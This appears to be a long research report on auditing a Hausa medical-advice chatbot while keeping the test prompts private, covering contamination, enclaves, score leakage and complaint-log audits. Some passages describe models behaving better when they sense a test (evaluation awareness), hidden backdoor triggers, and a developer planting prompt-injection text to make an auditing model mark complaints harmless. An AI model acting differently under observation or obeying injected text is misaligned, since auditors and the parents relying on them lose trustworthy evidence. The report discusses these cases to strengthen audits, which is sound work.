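A remedy for one of these risks may not address the others. The charity can write new prompts if the old ones are contaminated, but it cannot undo an exposure. Removing names protects the patient but does not stop developers from tuning a model to the benchmark.

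### How much a leak distorts a score

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, looked for leaked mathematics problems in 31 models. They gave each model the beginning of a problem, checked whether it continued with exactly the right words, and repeated the check with paraphrases. A model that does much better on the original wording has probably seen it before. About half of the models seemed to have trained on the practice portion of the problems, which developers may use but often don't disclose using. The evidence about the test portion was weaker, but one small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly continued every sampled passage in 25 test problems from the MATH benchmark. Trask and colleagues cite the study as strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half the models, which is fair only if training on the practice portion counts as leakage.

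Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a leak in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by contaminating models on purpose. They trained small models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million weights, and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems into the training text. Scores stayed close to those of a clean model with 10 copies or fewer, but jumped at about 100 copies. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so all of it came from memorisation.

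A stray log would expose a model to something closer to one copy of the charity's test than a hundred, so a single accident might barely change the score. But the effect grew with model size, and the largest model in the experiment had less than a thousandth as many weights as Llama 4 Maverick. Even one copy made the test text noticeably more predictable for almost every model. However, further training on fresh text weakened the effect, and commercial developers train on far more text than the experiment used. The experiment therefore shows the direction of the effect, but not how large it would be for a commercial chatbot.

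The risk also depends on what leaks. Schaeffer and colleagues included worked solutions with the problems, but a log of the charity's test would hold the prompts and the model's own answers, some of them dangerous. Training on those would not obviously improve the score. If the prompts leaked together with the pharmacists' marking rules, somebody could write 600 safe answers to train on. The charity should therefore guard the rules as carefully as the prompts.

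Newer evidence is clearer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have not yet had the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions. DeepSeek's model did the same for 9%. ERNIE even reproduced a typing error from one of the original problems. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. That adjustment is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions anyway.

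These benchmarks were all public, so the results show what can happen after publication, not how often a private test leaks through an API. The nearest evidence is a survey that Rajore and colleagues cite, which found that 42% of the research papers it reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In those papers, researchers had used services whose terms did not rule out training on what users typed, exposing a total of about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those items OpenAI trained on, if any.

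*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports a check for tuning, which leaves different traces. Researchers slightly changed 89 familiar programming tasks, and the success rate of Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, while that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Drops of this size suggest that the models had adapted to the test, although some of the changed tasks may have been harder. The charity could use the same method by keeping altered versions of some prompts, with a different medicine or a child of a different age. If a model does well on the originals and badly on the altered versions, its score on the originals is weak evidence of how it handles medicines in general.

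### Six ways to share a test

The table lists the main ways to share a benchmark, roughly from the weakest protection to the strongest.

| Way of sharing | What it protects | What stays exposed | What it asks of a small organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | nothing, apart from what a licence forbids | all the prompts, to everyone | almost no money or skill, but a careful check for personal details |
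| API testing | the prompts, from everyone except the developer | all the prompts, to the developer | probably a few dollars and a short program; acceptance of the standard terms |
| No-logging contract | the prompts, from storage and accidental training, if the developer keeps its word | the prompts while the model is answering | the developer's approval and someone to read the terms |
| Trusted intermediary | the prompts, from the developer | everything, to the intermediary | a confidentiality agreement and an intermediary both sides accept |
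| Sending the model to the data | the prompts, which never leave the organisation | the results it chooses to release | a suitable computer, someone to run it, and a contract that protects the weights |
| Enclave | the prompts and the weights | the agreed results, and whatever faulty code lets out | little computing, but a review of code and attestations, and agreements among several parties |

Sending the model to the data protects the prompts better than an enclave does, because the charity never uploads them. The enclave comes last in the table because it also protects the weights and a developer is more likely to agree to it.

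Hospitals have already tried sending models to data on a large scale. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an open platform that MLCommons created for this purpose. A committee defines a medical task and a way of scoring it. The owner of a model packs it into a container, a bundle of software that should run the same way on different machines. Each hospital downloads the container and runs the model on its own patients' scans, which stay in the hospital. It uploads the scores only after reviewing and approving them.

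The largest trial was a 2022 competition for models that outline brain tumours. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* reports that the organisers sent 41 models to 32 institutions on six continents. Staff at hospitals in Ibadan, Lagos and Kano co-wrote the paper, so this kind of work is not confined to rich countries. One GPU needed only 86 hours to run all 41 models on 100 patients, or about two hours per model, but getting the software to work took several weeks. The organisers fixed problems remotely using log files, emails and video calls, and found that communication was the main bottleneck. Five institutions could run only some of the models, mostly because of incompatible GPUs.

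The Hausa charity probably lacks the technical staff that a teaching hospital has to join those video calls. The competition's entrants were also willing to send their models out. A company with a valuable chatbot would not do so without protection for the model, which was still in development when Karargyris and colleagues wrote. Sending the model to the data therefore suits open-weight models, or a small specialised model whose owner wants the hospital's approval.

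MLCommons has since combined this approach with enclaves. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that MedPerf can now run on Google's cloud without letting Google or the other participants see the scans or the model's code. Mitchell also reports that one model was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another, a difference that testing at a single hospital could not have revealed.

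MedPerf's handling of contracts may be more useful to a small charity than its software. Karargyris and colleagues say hospitals normally need a data agreement before they share anything, which often takes several months or more. Because the platform fixes most of the technical safeguards in advance, MLCommons can offer standard terms for the rest, such as a ban on reverse-engineering the model. Local organisations could ask an auditor to offer similar terms, so that each charity does not have to negotiate with a developer's lawyers from scratch.

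If the charity mainly fears accidental contamination, a no-logging contract is decent protection at a low price. If it suspects that the developer would cheat, it needs an enclave or an intermediary. For prompts that could identify a patient, removing the identifying details first is better than relying on any arrangement that sends the prompts elsewhere.

### What the results give away

A test's results can leak information about its prompts even if nobody sees them. If the developer learns only how many of the charity's 600 prompts drew a dangerous answer, that number carries very little information, at most $\log_2 601 \approx 9.2$ bits. The same is true of the total out of 500 in the enclave audit, which also carries very little.

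If the charity reports a separate pass or fail for each prompt, the list can carry up to 600 bits. It usually carries less, because most answers pass. If each prompt independently has a 3% chance of failing, the list carries on average

$$600 \times \left(-0.03\log_2 0.03 - 0.97\log_2 0.97\right) \approx 117 \text{ bits}.$$

Both figures are far smaller than the prompts themselves, which would take up about 480,000 bits as an ordinary text file at 100 characters each. A developer could not reconstruct the prompts' wording from one set of marks, but it doesn't need the wording to improve its score.

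Repeated runs are a bigger problem. Sixty-five totals could in principle carry as much information as the full list of 600 pass/fail marks. Overlapping tests can also reveal individual results. If the charity reports the number of failures among 600 prompts, withdraws one prompt, and reports again on the same answers, anyone can subtract one total from the other to find out whether that prompt had failed.

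A developer can also get a better score by luck. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a leading AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published the best score. If 27 equally dangerous versions of a chatbot gave dangerous answers to an average of 18 of the charity's 600 prompts, and their totals differed only by chance, the lowest total would typically be about 10. The developer could then claim to have cut dangerous answers by almost half, even though no version was safer than the others.

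When many people use a hidden test, they can overfit to it without seeing its tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest built on the ARC-AGI puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. The organisers acknowledged a risk that entrants had overfitted to those tasks.

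One defence is to release a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, so that developers learn nothing from small, lucky changes. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this works less well when a benchmark reports several scores, since a model can then be the best in many different ways. Let $k$ be the number of models that developers submit, each chosen using earlier results. If the number of scores is fixed, the number of questions the test needs grows like $\log k$. If the number of scores grows in proportion to $\log k$, the test needs about $\sqrt{k}$ questions in the worst case. Raising $k$ from 100 to 10,000 doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by ten.

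They also attacked four real benchmarks, each with five to ten separate scores. Their program took two existing models and made thousands of random rules for deciding which model should answer each question. It then used the benchmark's feedback to combine these rules into a final one by majority vote. When the benchmark revealed only new records in the overall score, the final rule came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in an average of 49% of trials. The average was 95% when the benchmark also revealed the separate scores of any entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every score. On HELM Lite, one of the four benchmarks, this extra feedback raised the figure from 1% to 99%.

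The attack took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. In an enclave, nothing runs without the charity's approval, and it would never approve that many runs. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes such overfitting, but cite a study of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting. So the charity doesn't need to refuse a second test. It could allow one run before the developer makes repairs and one afterwards, agree in advance that both results count, and report a total with perhaps two or three sub-scores.

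Publishing examples reveals far more of a benchmark than publishing scores. A published example of a failure usually includes the whole prompt, and may reveal other prompts written from the same template. The model's answers reveal nearly as much. If an answer begins with the right dose of paracetamol for a two-year-old with a fever, the question is easy to guess, so the charity has to keep the answers from the developer too.

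### How can a developer fix what it never sees?

The charity tests the chatbot so that fewer parents get dangerous advice. If the developer learns only that 18 of 600 answers were dangerous, it knows that its model has a problem in Hausa but not what the problem is. If it sees all 18 failures, it could fix only those answers and leave the underlying fault in place.

The usual compromise is to split the benchmark into practice and official prompts, as AILuminate does. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes two ways for developers to practise. They can run the practice prompts themselves with an open-source judge as often as they like. They can also use an online version that is closer to the official test, with MLCommons' private judge and about half of the full prompt set. They may use those results internally but may not publish them under MLCommons' name.

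A split also helps to detect narrow repairs. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites FACTS Grounding, a benchmark with half of its test set public. A model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it, deliberately or not. If a model failed 1% of the charity's 100 practice prompts and 8% of its 500 hidden ones, the difference would be very unlikely to come from chance, but a difference between 1% and 3% easily could. The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally difficult and have no near-identical questions in common.

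The charity can also retire prompts, which means showing them to the developer after an audit and never scoring them again. Retiring only the failures would give the developer the prompts it needs, but it would bias the next test. If a model fails 30 of 500 prompts and the charity removes those 30, the unchanged model will get a perfect score on the other 470 if it gives the same answers again. To avoid this, the charity would have to replace each retired prompt with a new one of the same kind and similar difficulty, or retire some successes too, and either way the pharmacists would have to write more prompts.

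Describing the type of failure may help the developer most relative to how much of the benchmark it reveals. The charity might report that the chatbot often tells parents to give "a spoon" of syrup without saying what size of spoon. The developer can then write a thousand questions about liquid medicines, in Hausa and perhaps in other languages, and check the repair without seeing any of the hidden prompts. Working hard on that one fault is in a sense tuning to the test, but it also removes the harm. The developer could still repair only what the charity described, so the next report should give separate results for the faults the charity disclosed and for everything else.

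These schemes should not delay an urgent warning. If the pharmacists find advice that could kill a child, they should send the developer the full prompt and answer that day and write a replacement prompt later.

### Sharing among local organisations

Hausa speakers also live in Niger, and a health group there might want to use the same prompts. Sharing them would save the group months of work, but it would also put the test on more laptops, and one careless upload would spoil it for everyone. If the partner published a French translation, that would also partly compromise the Hausa original, because contamination can carry over between languages.

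A local organisation can still share some of its work safely. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, separate a benchmark's content from its design. The content includes the prompts, answer keys and marking rules. The design describes what the test measures and includes evidence that it measures this. The researchers argue for keeping the content private and publishing the design, as the College Board does with the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The charity could publish its list of medicine topics, its definition of a dangerous answer, and figures on how often two pharmacists agreed. The group in Niger could then write its own prompts to the same design, and the two could compare results without exchanging prompts.

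MLCommons is similarly strict internally. According to Trask and colleagues, suppliers working under non-disclosure rules wrote the AILuminate prompts used in the Gemini pilot, and MLCommons did not share them broadly even with members of its working groups.

Fewer people can catch mistakes in a confidential benchmark. After the brain-tumour competition, one of the organisers reviewed 1,201 test cases that 16 institutions were able to share and found major errors in the reference markings of 125 of them, about one in ten. The institutions had not noticed these errors in their own data. Before it accuses a company of giving dangerous advice, the charity should let at least one outside pharmacist read a sample of its prompts and marking rules under a confidentiality agreement.

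### Consent, payment and community control

Realistic prompts are often based on real people's questions. Samiksha, for example, adapted questions that people had asked a chatbot. Someone who asks a health chatbot about a rash has not agreed to let an AI company receive the question. A consent form should treat testing, sharing with other groups and training as separate uses, because a person might accept one and refuse the others. It should also explain that if someone withdraws consent, the charity can delete their prompt from its own files but can't remove it from a model that has already trained on it.

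The brain-tumour project is an example of careful consent. The institutions that released scans for training and validation had signed consent from their patients and approval from review boards. Only 16 of the 32 institutions that ran the test could share their test scans with the organisers afterwards, and the organisers had too little information about the test cases to explain many of the models' failures.

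Data protection law adds duties that encryption may not remove. Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 treats health information as sensitive and restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries, and an enclave may well be in another country. Karargyris and colleagues also say that no technical measure should fully replace legal obligations. The simplest solution is to keep personal data out of the test. The pharmacists can invent their prompts, or change the age, place and family details in a real question while keeping whatever makes the answer dangerous.

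Karargyris and colleagues observe that a hospital may carry more of the risk of sharing data than an AI developer does, and get much less of the eventual benefit. The same could happen to a charity whose prompts help a company sell its chatbot across West Africa. If the charity charges a fee, the contract should say whether it covers one audit, several audits, or the prompts themselves. The charity also needs an agreement with its writers, since a pharmacist paid to help with a safety test may object if the charity later sells her work as training data.

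Some communities have written such limits into licences. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected a large archive of te reo Māori recordings and uses them to build speech technology. It regards itself as the recordings' guardian rather than their owner, and its Kaitiakitanga licence makes access depend on benefit to Māori. Legal researchers at the University of Pretoria developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence for African data. It gives users in developing countries easier terms than users in rich countries, who are expected to provide some benefit in return. Unlike ordinary open licences, both address the problem that the companies best able to profit from free data are usually far from the people who supplied it.

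A licence for the Hausa prompts could allow any health ministry to use them in audits, let other Hausa-speaking groups adapt them, and forbid training and resale. It would work well among organisations that want to stay on good terms. It is weaker against a distant developer, because the charity would have to discover a breach before it could complain, and developers seldom say what is in their training data. Xu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a "Benchmark Transparency Card" with each model, declaring which benchmarks they had used and how. Without such declarations, a community keeps more control by running tests for other people than by giving them copies.

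## What can be audited beyond questions and answers?

The charity's prompts can reveal only faults that appear in the chatbot's answers. Some auditors also want to examine the calculations inside the model, or the developer's records, such as complaints from users. Developers are even more reluctant to share these, but an enclave could let an auditor examine them without taking a copy.

### Why answers may not be enough

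A model may behave better when its input looks like a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls this "evaluation awareness" and describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. Researchers edited the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before an answer. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages that speculated about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Ordinary API customers could not run this experiment, because the API doesn't let them edit the model's reasoning.

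The chain of thought does not always mention the test. For this reason, some researchers look at activations, the numbers that a model calculates as it processes a text. In the simplest method, they collect prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like everyday use, and average the activations for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction,

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{test}} - \bar{a}_{\text{use}}.$$

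For a new prompt with activations $a$, a high $v \cdot a$ suggests that the model is treating the prompt as a test. Researchers can also steer the model by subtracting some of $v$ from its activations as it runs, to see whether its behaviour changes.

Anthropic used similar probes on its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in the written reasoning. When its researchers suppressed the relevant activations, some kinds of bad behaviour increased.

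Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and would benefit from deeper access, wrote the piece with AVERI, which wants more auditing. The experiments are still good evidence that some tests of deception need more than a model's answers. They are weak evidence about medical advice, because Apollo Research gives no example of a model recommending safer doses when it seemed to be under test. The charity can also cheaply make its tests harder to recognise by writing prompts that look like messages from real parents, including the spelling mistakes.

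### Which local harms need a look inside?

Auditors can test for most of the local harms in the Indian and African benchmarks using only questions and answers. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose, repeats a caste insult or recommends a helpline in another country, a person who knows the place can recognise the harm from the answer. The charity can also detect safeguards that weaken outside English by asking the same question in English and Hausa.

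Rare failures are harder to find this way. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous dose once in every 200 attempts at the same question. Even if the charity asked 100 times, it would see only safe answers with probability $0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$. An auditor who can see the probability of each possible next token could calculate the risk more directly:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \prod_{i} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}),$$

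where $t_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer. There are many ways to word the same bad advice, so the auditor would have to add up several answers, or look only at the number that follows "give the child". For a chatbot with millions of users, a failure that occurs once in 200 attempts is worth finding.

Hidden triggers are a stronger reason for deeper access. Someone could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears, perhaps the name of a political party. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, warns that tests based only on answers have been unreliable at finding such backdoors. An election commission choosing a foreign supplier might have more reason to worry about this than a health charity.

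If a bank in India uses a model to assess loan applications, an auditor can test for caste discrimination by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for a surname associated with a particular caste. This would reveal much of the unequal treatment without access to the model's internals. Activations might help explain it, for example by showing that the model infers caste from the surname. But that inference might not affect the decision, so the auditor would have to suppress it and see whether the decision changed.

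### Inspecting a model without taking its weights

Developers have reason to be careful about deeper access. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses this as an example of accidental exposure. The report, from the British defence think tank RUSI, had support from Google.

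Access that stops well short of the weights can also leak secrets. To choose each token, a model turns a list of $d$ internal numbers, $h$, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$\ell = Uh.$$

The lists of scores all lie in a space of at most $d$ dimensions, and $d$ is usually much smaller than the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. An auditor who collects more than $d$ complete lists can therefore usually work out $d$, which a developer may regard as a trade secret. According to Hurel and colleagues, researchers have gone further and extracted part of a commercial model.

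Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has been working on a compromise. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argued that auditors need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. The later architecture, which *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* sets out, has three main parts:

- An enclave holds the weights and runs the model.
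- A fixed interface gives the auditor a limited set of measurements, but never the weights themselves.
- An exit system filters and limits everything that leaves the enclave.

McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) write in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the interface would let an auditor record activations, steer the model, see which specialised parts of it handle a text, and measure how sensitive its output is to each part of the input.

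The limit on exports matters because activations contain a lot of data. Suppose one layer of a model produces 6,000 16-bit numbers for every token. For 500 prompt-and-answer pairs of 300 tokens each, that layer alone would produce 1.8 GB. If the analysis runs inside the enclave and releases one eight-bit score per prompt, only 4,000 bits leave. The developer would also want a limit for the whole audit, since an auditor could otherwise collect a lot of data through many small requests.

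The architecture comes in three versions that distribute trust differently. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes enclaves as ready for production but says the measuring interface still needs building and testing.

### The test on GLM-5.1

Pour Demain has since tried part of the idea on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, using eight H200 GPUs. It took the measurements with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who wrote the account of the test, work for Tinfoil, whose enclave platform hosted it.

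They report that the enclave slowed the model by 33 to 38% with the inspection tool attached and by about 5 to 7% in ordinary use. Their more detailed figures for GLM-5.1 are 33.4% and 6.7%. The 38% and the timings in this table seem to come from a second model, which they don't name.

| Set-up | Outside an enclave | Inside an enclave | Added by the enclave | Added for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
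| Ordinary use, with the GPU's instructions recorded | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Recording off, no inspection tool | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33.1% | not reported |
| Recording off, inspection tool attached | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38.3% | 33.4% |

A processor normally has to send a GPU hundreds of instructions to produce each token. To save time, the software records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. The inspection tool copies activations by running a small piece of code at each layer, but a replay skips that code. The tool therefore turns the recording off, so the processor sends every instruction separately. The enclave encrypts that traffic, so its overhead grows with the number of instructions. The middle row of the table is good evidence for this explanation, because turning off the recording caused most of the extra overhead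 even without the tool.

However, most of the delay comes from turning off the recording and attaching the tool, which made the second model about 3.5 times slower even outside an enclave. With the enclave as well, it was about 4.9 times slower than in ordinary use outside one. At that rate, a 12-minute test would take just under an hour, which is still quick for an audit. Software could reduce the delay by keeping the recording on for layers that the auditor doesn't need to see, but McCann-Sayles and Verma leave this for later.

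The test is useful partly because it used several GPUs. In June 2026, Tinfoil (2026) could find only one earlier paper on enclaves spanning several of Nvidia's H100-generation GPUs, and that paper had emulated some of the software. Google's pilot with Gemini needed only one GPU. But the developer had nothing to lose because the model's weights were public, so the test does not show that a company would accept this interface for a secret model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the same gap more generally, between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

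### An auditor-in-a-box for private records

Some important evidence is outside the model, in records such as user complaints. Suppose the developer has received hundreds of complaints from Nigeria about the model's medical advice. The health ministry would like to know about them, but they contain users' private messages, and the developer may also want to avoid embarrassment.

A proposal known as the auditor-in-a-box uses an open-weight language model to read such records inside an enclave. The two sides first sign a plan that specifies the inputs, every step of the computation and the output. For the Nigerian complaints, the audit might go like this:

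1. The ministry and the developer agree to examine all complaints from Nigeria between July and September. They write the instructions for the model and choose a threshold of 50 complaints about dangerous medical advice.
2. Both sides check the enclave's attestation, and the developer uploads the encrypted complaint log.
3. The model reads each complaint and marks it if it alleges dangerous medical advice. Ordinary code counts the marks.
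4. The code releases "yes" if there are at least 50 marks and "no" if there are fewer.

Ordinary code controls the output, so each run releases at most one bit, even if the model malfunctions. The developer would still need to limit the number of runs, because ten yes-or-no questions with different thresholds are enough to find the exact count if it is between 0 and 1,023.

The ministry might prefer a written summary of the complaints, but a one-bit result avoids most of the risk that a summary would leak private information. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, found that a model in an enclave can still reveal private inputs through its answers. They trained models to resist this, then used another model to check each answer and rewrite any that revealed too much. This reduced leaks to a negligible level in their tests on models with 7 to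 9 billion weights. The time an answer takes can also leak information by revealing the answer's length, so their system makes every answer take equally long.

The proposal's designers have built an open-source prototype that runs sample plans in a real enclave. Nobody has yet used it to audit a developer's complaint log, and such an audit would face several problems.

#### Agreeing the plan

The instructions to the model determine what counts as dangerous advice. If the developer insists on counting only complaints that mention an injury, a complaint from a mother who noticed the wrong dose in time would not count. The two sides can test the wording on invented complaints before they sign, since both can run the open model themselves.

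That openness also makes it easier for a developer to cheat. The developer could test sentences privately until it found one that made the model mark every complaint as harmless, then hide that sentence in the log, which is called prompt injection. A secret model would be harder to practise against, but at least one side would have to trust it without inspecting it. Alternatively, several auditors could supply models and take a majority vote.

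#### False alarms and missed complaints

Suppose the log contains 20,000 complaints, of which 20 are about dangerous medical advice. A model that catches 95% of these but wrongly marks 1% of the others would mark about 219 complaints. The result would be "yes", although the true number is well below 50.

If the two sides know the model's error rates, they can correct the count. Let $F$ be the number of marks, $N$ the number of complaints, $s$ the share of real cases that the model catches and $f$ the share of other complaints that it wrongly marks. The estimate is

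$$\hat{n} = \frac{F - fN}{s - f} = \frac{219 - 200}{0.95 - 0.01} \approx 20.$$

This correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the real rate were 0.9% instead of 1%, the model would mark about 199 complaints, and the estimate would fall to roughly zero.

The proposal deals with false alarms through appeals. A developer that thinks the result is wrong can submit more context to the enclave, which checks it under rules both sides have signed. A public log records failed appeals too, so others can see if a developer keeps trying small changes until one works. The designers argue that the model can therefore err on the side of marking too much.

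This is sensible for false alarms, but nobody is likely to appeal a missed complaint, because the developer has no reason to point it out and the ministry can't see it. Missed complaints may also be more common in Hausa than in English, because some safety filters handle less widely used languages badly. Before signing the plan, the charity should write a few hundred Hausa complaints with known answers and measure how many the model gets wrong.

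#### Doctored records

An enclave can prove that the agreed program read a particular file, but not that the file was complete. Duddu and He's system signs a hash of each private input, but if the developer had already deleted the worst complaints from a file, the system would sign a hash of the altered version.

The enclave would do better to query the developer's live complaint system than to accept a file. An auditor would first have to visit the company, find out where complaints are stored and confirm that the enclave is connected to the right place. They would also have to return from time to time, because the company could later send Nigerian complaints somewhere else.

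Receipts offer a cheaper check. If every complaint produces a receipt number, the charity can collect receipts from people it has helped, and the enclave can check whether all of those complaints are in the log. If the developer has deleted a random share $q$ of the complaints, $k$ receipts will expose it with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

If a developer deleted 10% of complaints, checking twenty receipts would reveal it about 88% of the time, but the chance falls to about 18% if only 1% were deleted. A dishonest developer would probably delete the most serious complaints first, so receipts for those are the most valuable.

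#### Missing context

A complaint such as "it told me the wrong amount" may be impossible to judge without the conversation, which could be in another database or already deleted. The log may also record the wrong country for anyone who uses a foreign phone number. Complaints might be few only because the form is available only in English, or because parents did not realise the advice was wrong. The plan should therefore allow a third result, "not enough information", even though this takes slightly more than one bit.

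#### Questions about training data

The same approach could answer questions about training data, some of which need only a simple program rather than an AI model. One program could search the data for the charity's prompts and report whether it found any, without showing the data to the charity or the prompts to the developer. This would check directly for contamination, but only in the data the developer submitted. Another program could measure how much of the safety training data was in Hausa.

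Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes much broader reviews that cover training datasets, reward signals, intermediate versions of the model and the developer's response to warning signs. For a health ministry, knowing how much Hausa safety training a model received may well be more useful than a map of its activations, because it suggests what the developer should fix.

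### Access tiers and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels, and Hurel and colleagues adopt them:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. The auditor can question the model and see its answers.
- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information. The auditor can also see things such as token probabilities and some activations, and can retrain the model on chosen examples.
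- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. The auditor can examine and change the model's internal workings and read detailed records of how the developer built and tested it.

The boundaries differ between the two papers. Charnock and colleagues list raw chain of thought under black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues put it in AL2. A contract should therefore name the actual data instead of promising "AL2 access".

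The Hausa test needs only AL1 access, whether it runs through an API or in an enclave. Pour Demain's interface falls between AL2 and AL3 because it allows steering and other deep measurements but never releases the weights. The complaint audit doesn't fit neatly into these levels, since it examines the company's records instead of the model. Charnock and colleagues' minimal tier includes a list of the types of incident that a developer tracks, but this provides far less information than a count based on the complaints themselves.

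AVERI's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident outsiders can be in the conclusions of an audit of the whole company, whereas access levels describe what an auditor can see. Brundage and colleagues define four AALs and give very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Typical audit | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | a few weeks or months of API access to several versions, with some private information | dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious failures of safeguards | any deliberate concealment | \$300,000 to \$600,000 |
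| AAL-2, moderate | months of grey-box access, with internal documents and staff interviews | negligence and selective reporting | sophisticated fraud and secret training runs | about \$1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | several years of white-box access, with authority to examine anything | most concealment | deception that compromises the monitoring itself | several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous checks, including hardware tests and unannounced inspections | deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | entirely new methods of evasion | several million dollars a year |

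In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Hardware attestation is one of the methods listed for AAL-4, but using an enclave does not raise an audit to that level. Google's Gemini pilot used attestation but was too narrow to reach even AAL-1. The Hausa test would also fall short of AAL-1 on its own. The complaint audit would provide a small part of the evidence for AAL-2, where auditors expect information about past incidents.

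At AAL-2, auditors also check that the model they tested is the one on sale by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' behaviour. This would help the Hausa charity if the developer refused to run its public service in an enclave.

Even the cheapest level costs far more than a small charity could afford, so the charity would probably have to contribute its test to a larger audit. Brundage and colleagues expect lead auditors at AAL-2 to hire subcontractors for specialised subjects. Their examples are security and biosafety, but a team of Hausa-speaking pharmacists could also work as a subcontractor.

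## What does a good score leave unproved?

Suppose the Hausa charity's test becomes part of a larger audit, with all 600 prompts kept hidden. The enclave works, nothing leaks, and the chatbot gives dangerous answers to 30 prompts, or 5%. The health ministry can now be fairly sure that one particular model gave those answers. But it wants to know whether parents who ask the chatbot about medicines get safe advice, and the score doesn't show that, even if every signature and hash is correct.

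### Is the tested model the one people use?

A commitment to the weights ties the score to one file, but parents never see that file and can't tell whether the chatbot uses it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, an early design from 2024, would require the developer to prove the score, then prove with every answer that the same weights produced it. Such proofs still take too much GPU time for a busy chatbot. In attested serving, the public chatbot also runs in an enclave that checks the weights' hash. This takes much less computation, but the developer has to agree to it.

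If the developer refuses, outsiders can still compare behaviour. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem. The tester collects answers from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could plausibly come from the same source. The charity has no trusted copy of a closed model, but the enclave could act as one. During the audit, the charity could also run a few hundred harmless prompts, export the answers, and later put the same prompts to the public chatbot.

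*KBF* (2026) describes a similar method that compares a reseller's API with the developer's official one to check whether the reseller has swapped the model. It detected all 155 substitutions in its main test and wrongly flagged none of 16 honest services. However, it uses the official API as the standard, so it can't detect a developer swapping the model there.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a more sensitive check, based on the random numbers chatbots use to choose each token. If the provider uses an agreed starting number, or seed, someone with the same weights can replay the answer and should get the same token more than 98% of the time. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version compressed to four bits per weight. But the replay requires the weights, so outsiders can't use the method on a closed model. An enclave that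 already held the weights could perhaps do the replay for the charity, if the developer disclosed its seeds and its rules for choosing tokens.

Developers can use the method themselves to catch accidental differences between the tested and public versions of a model. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

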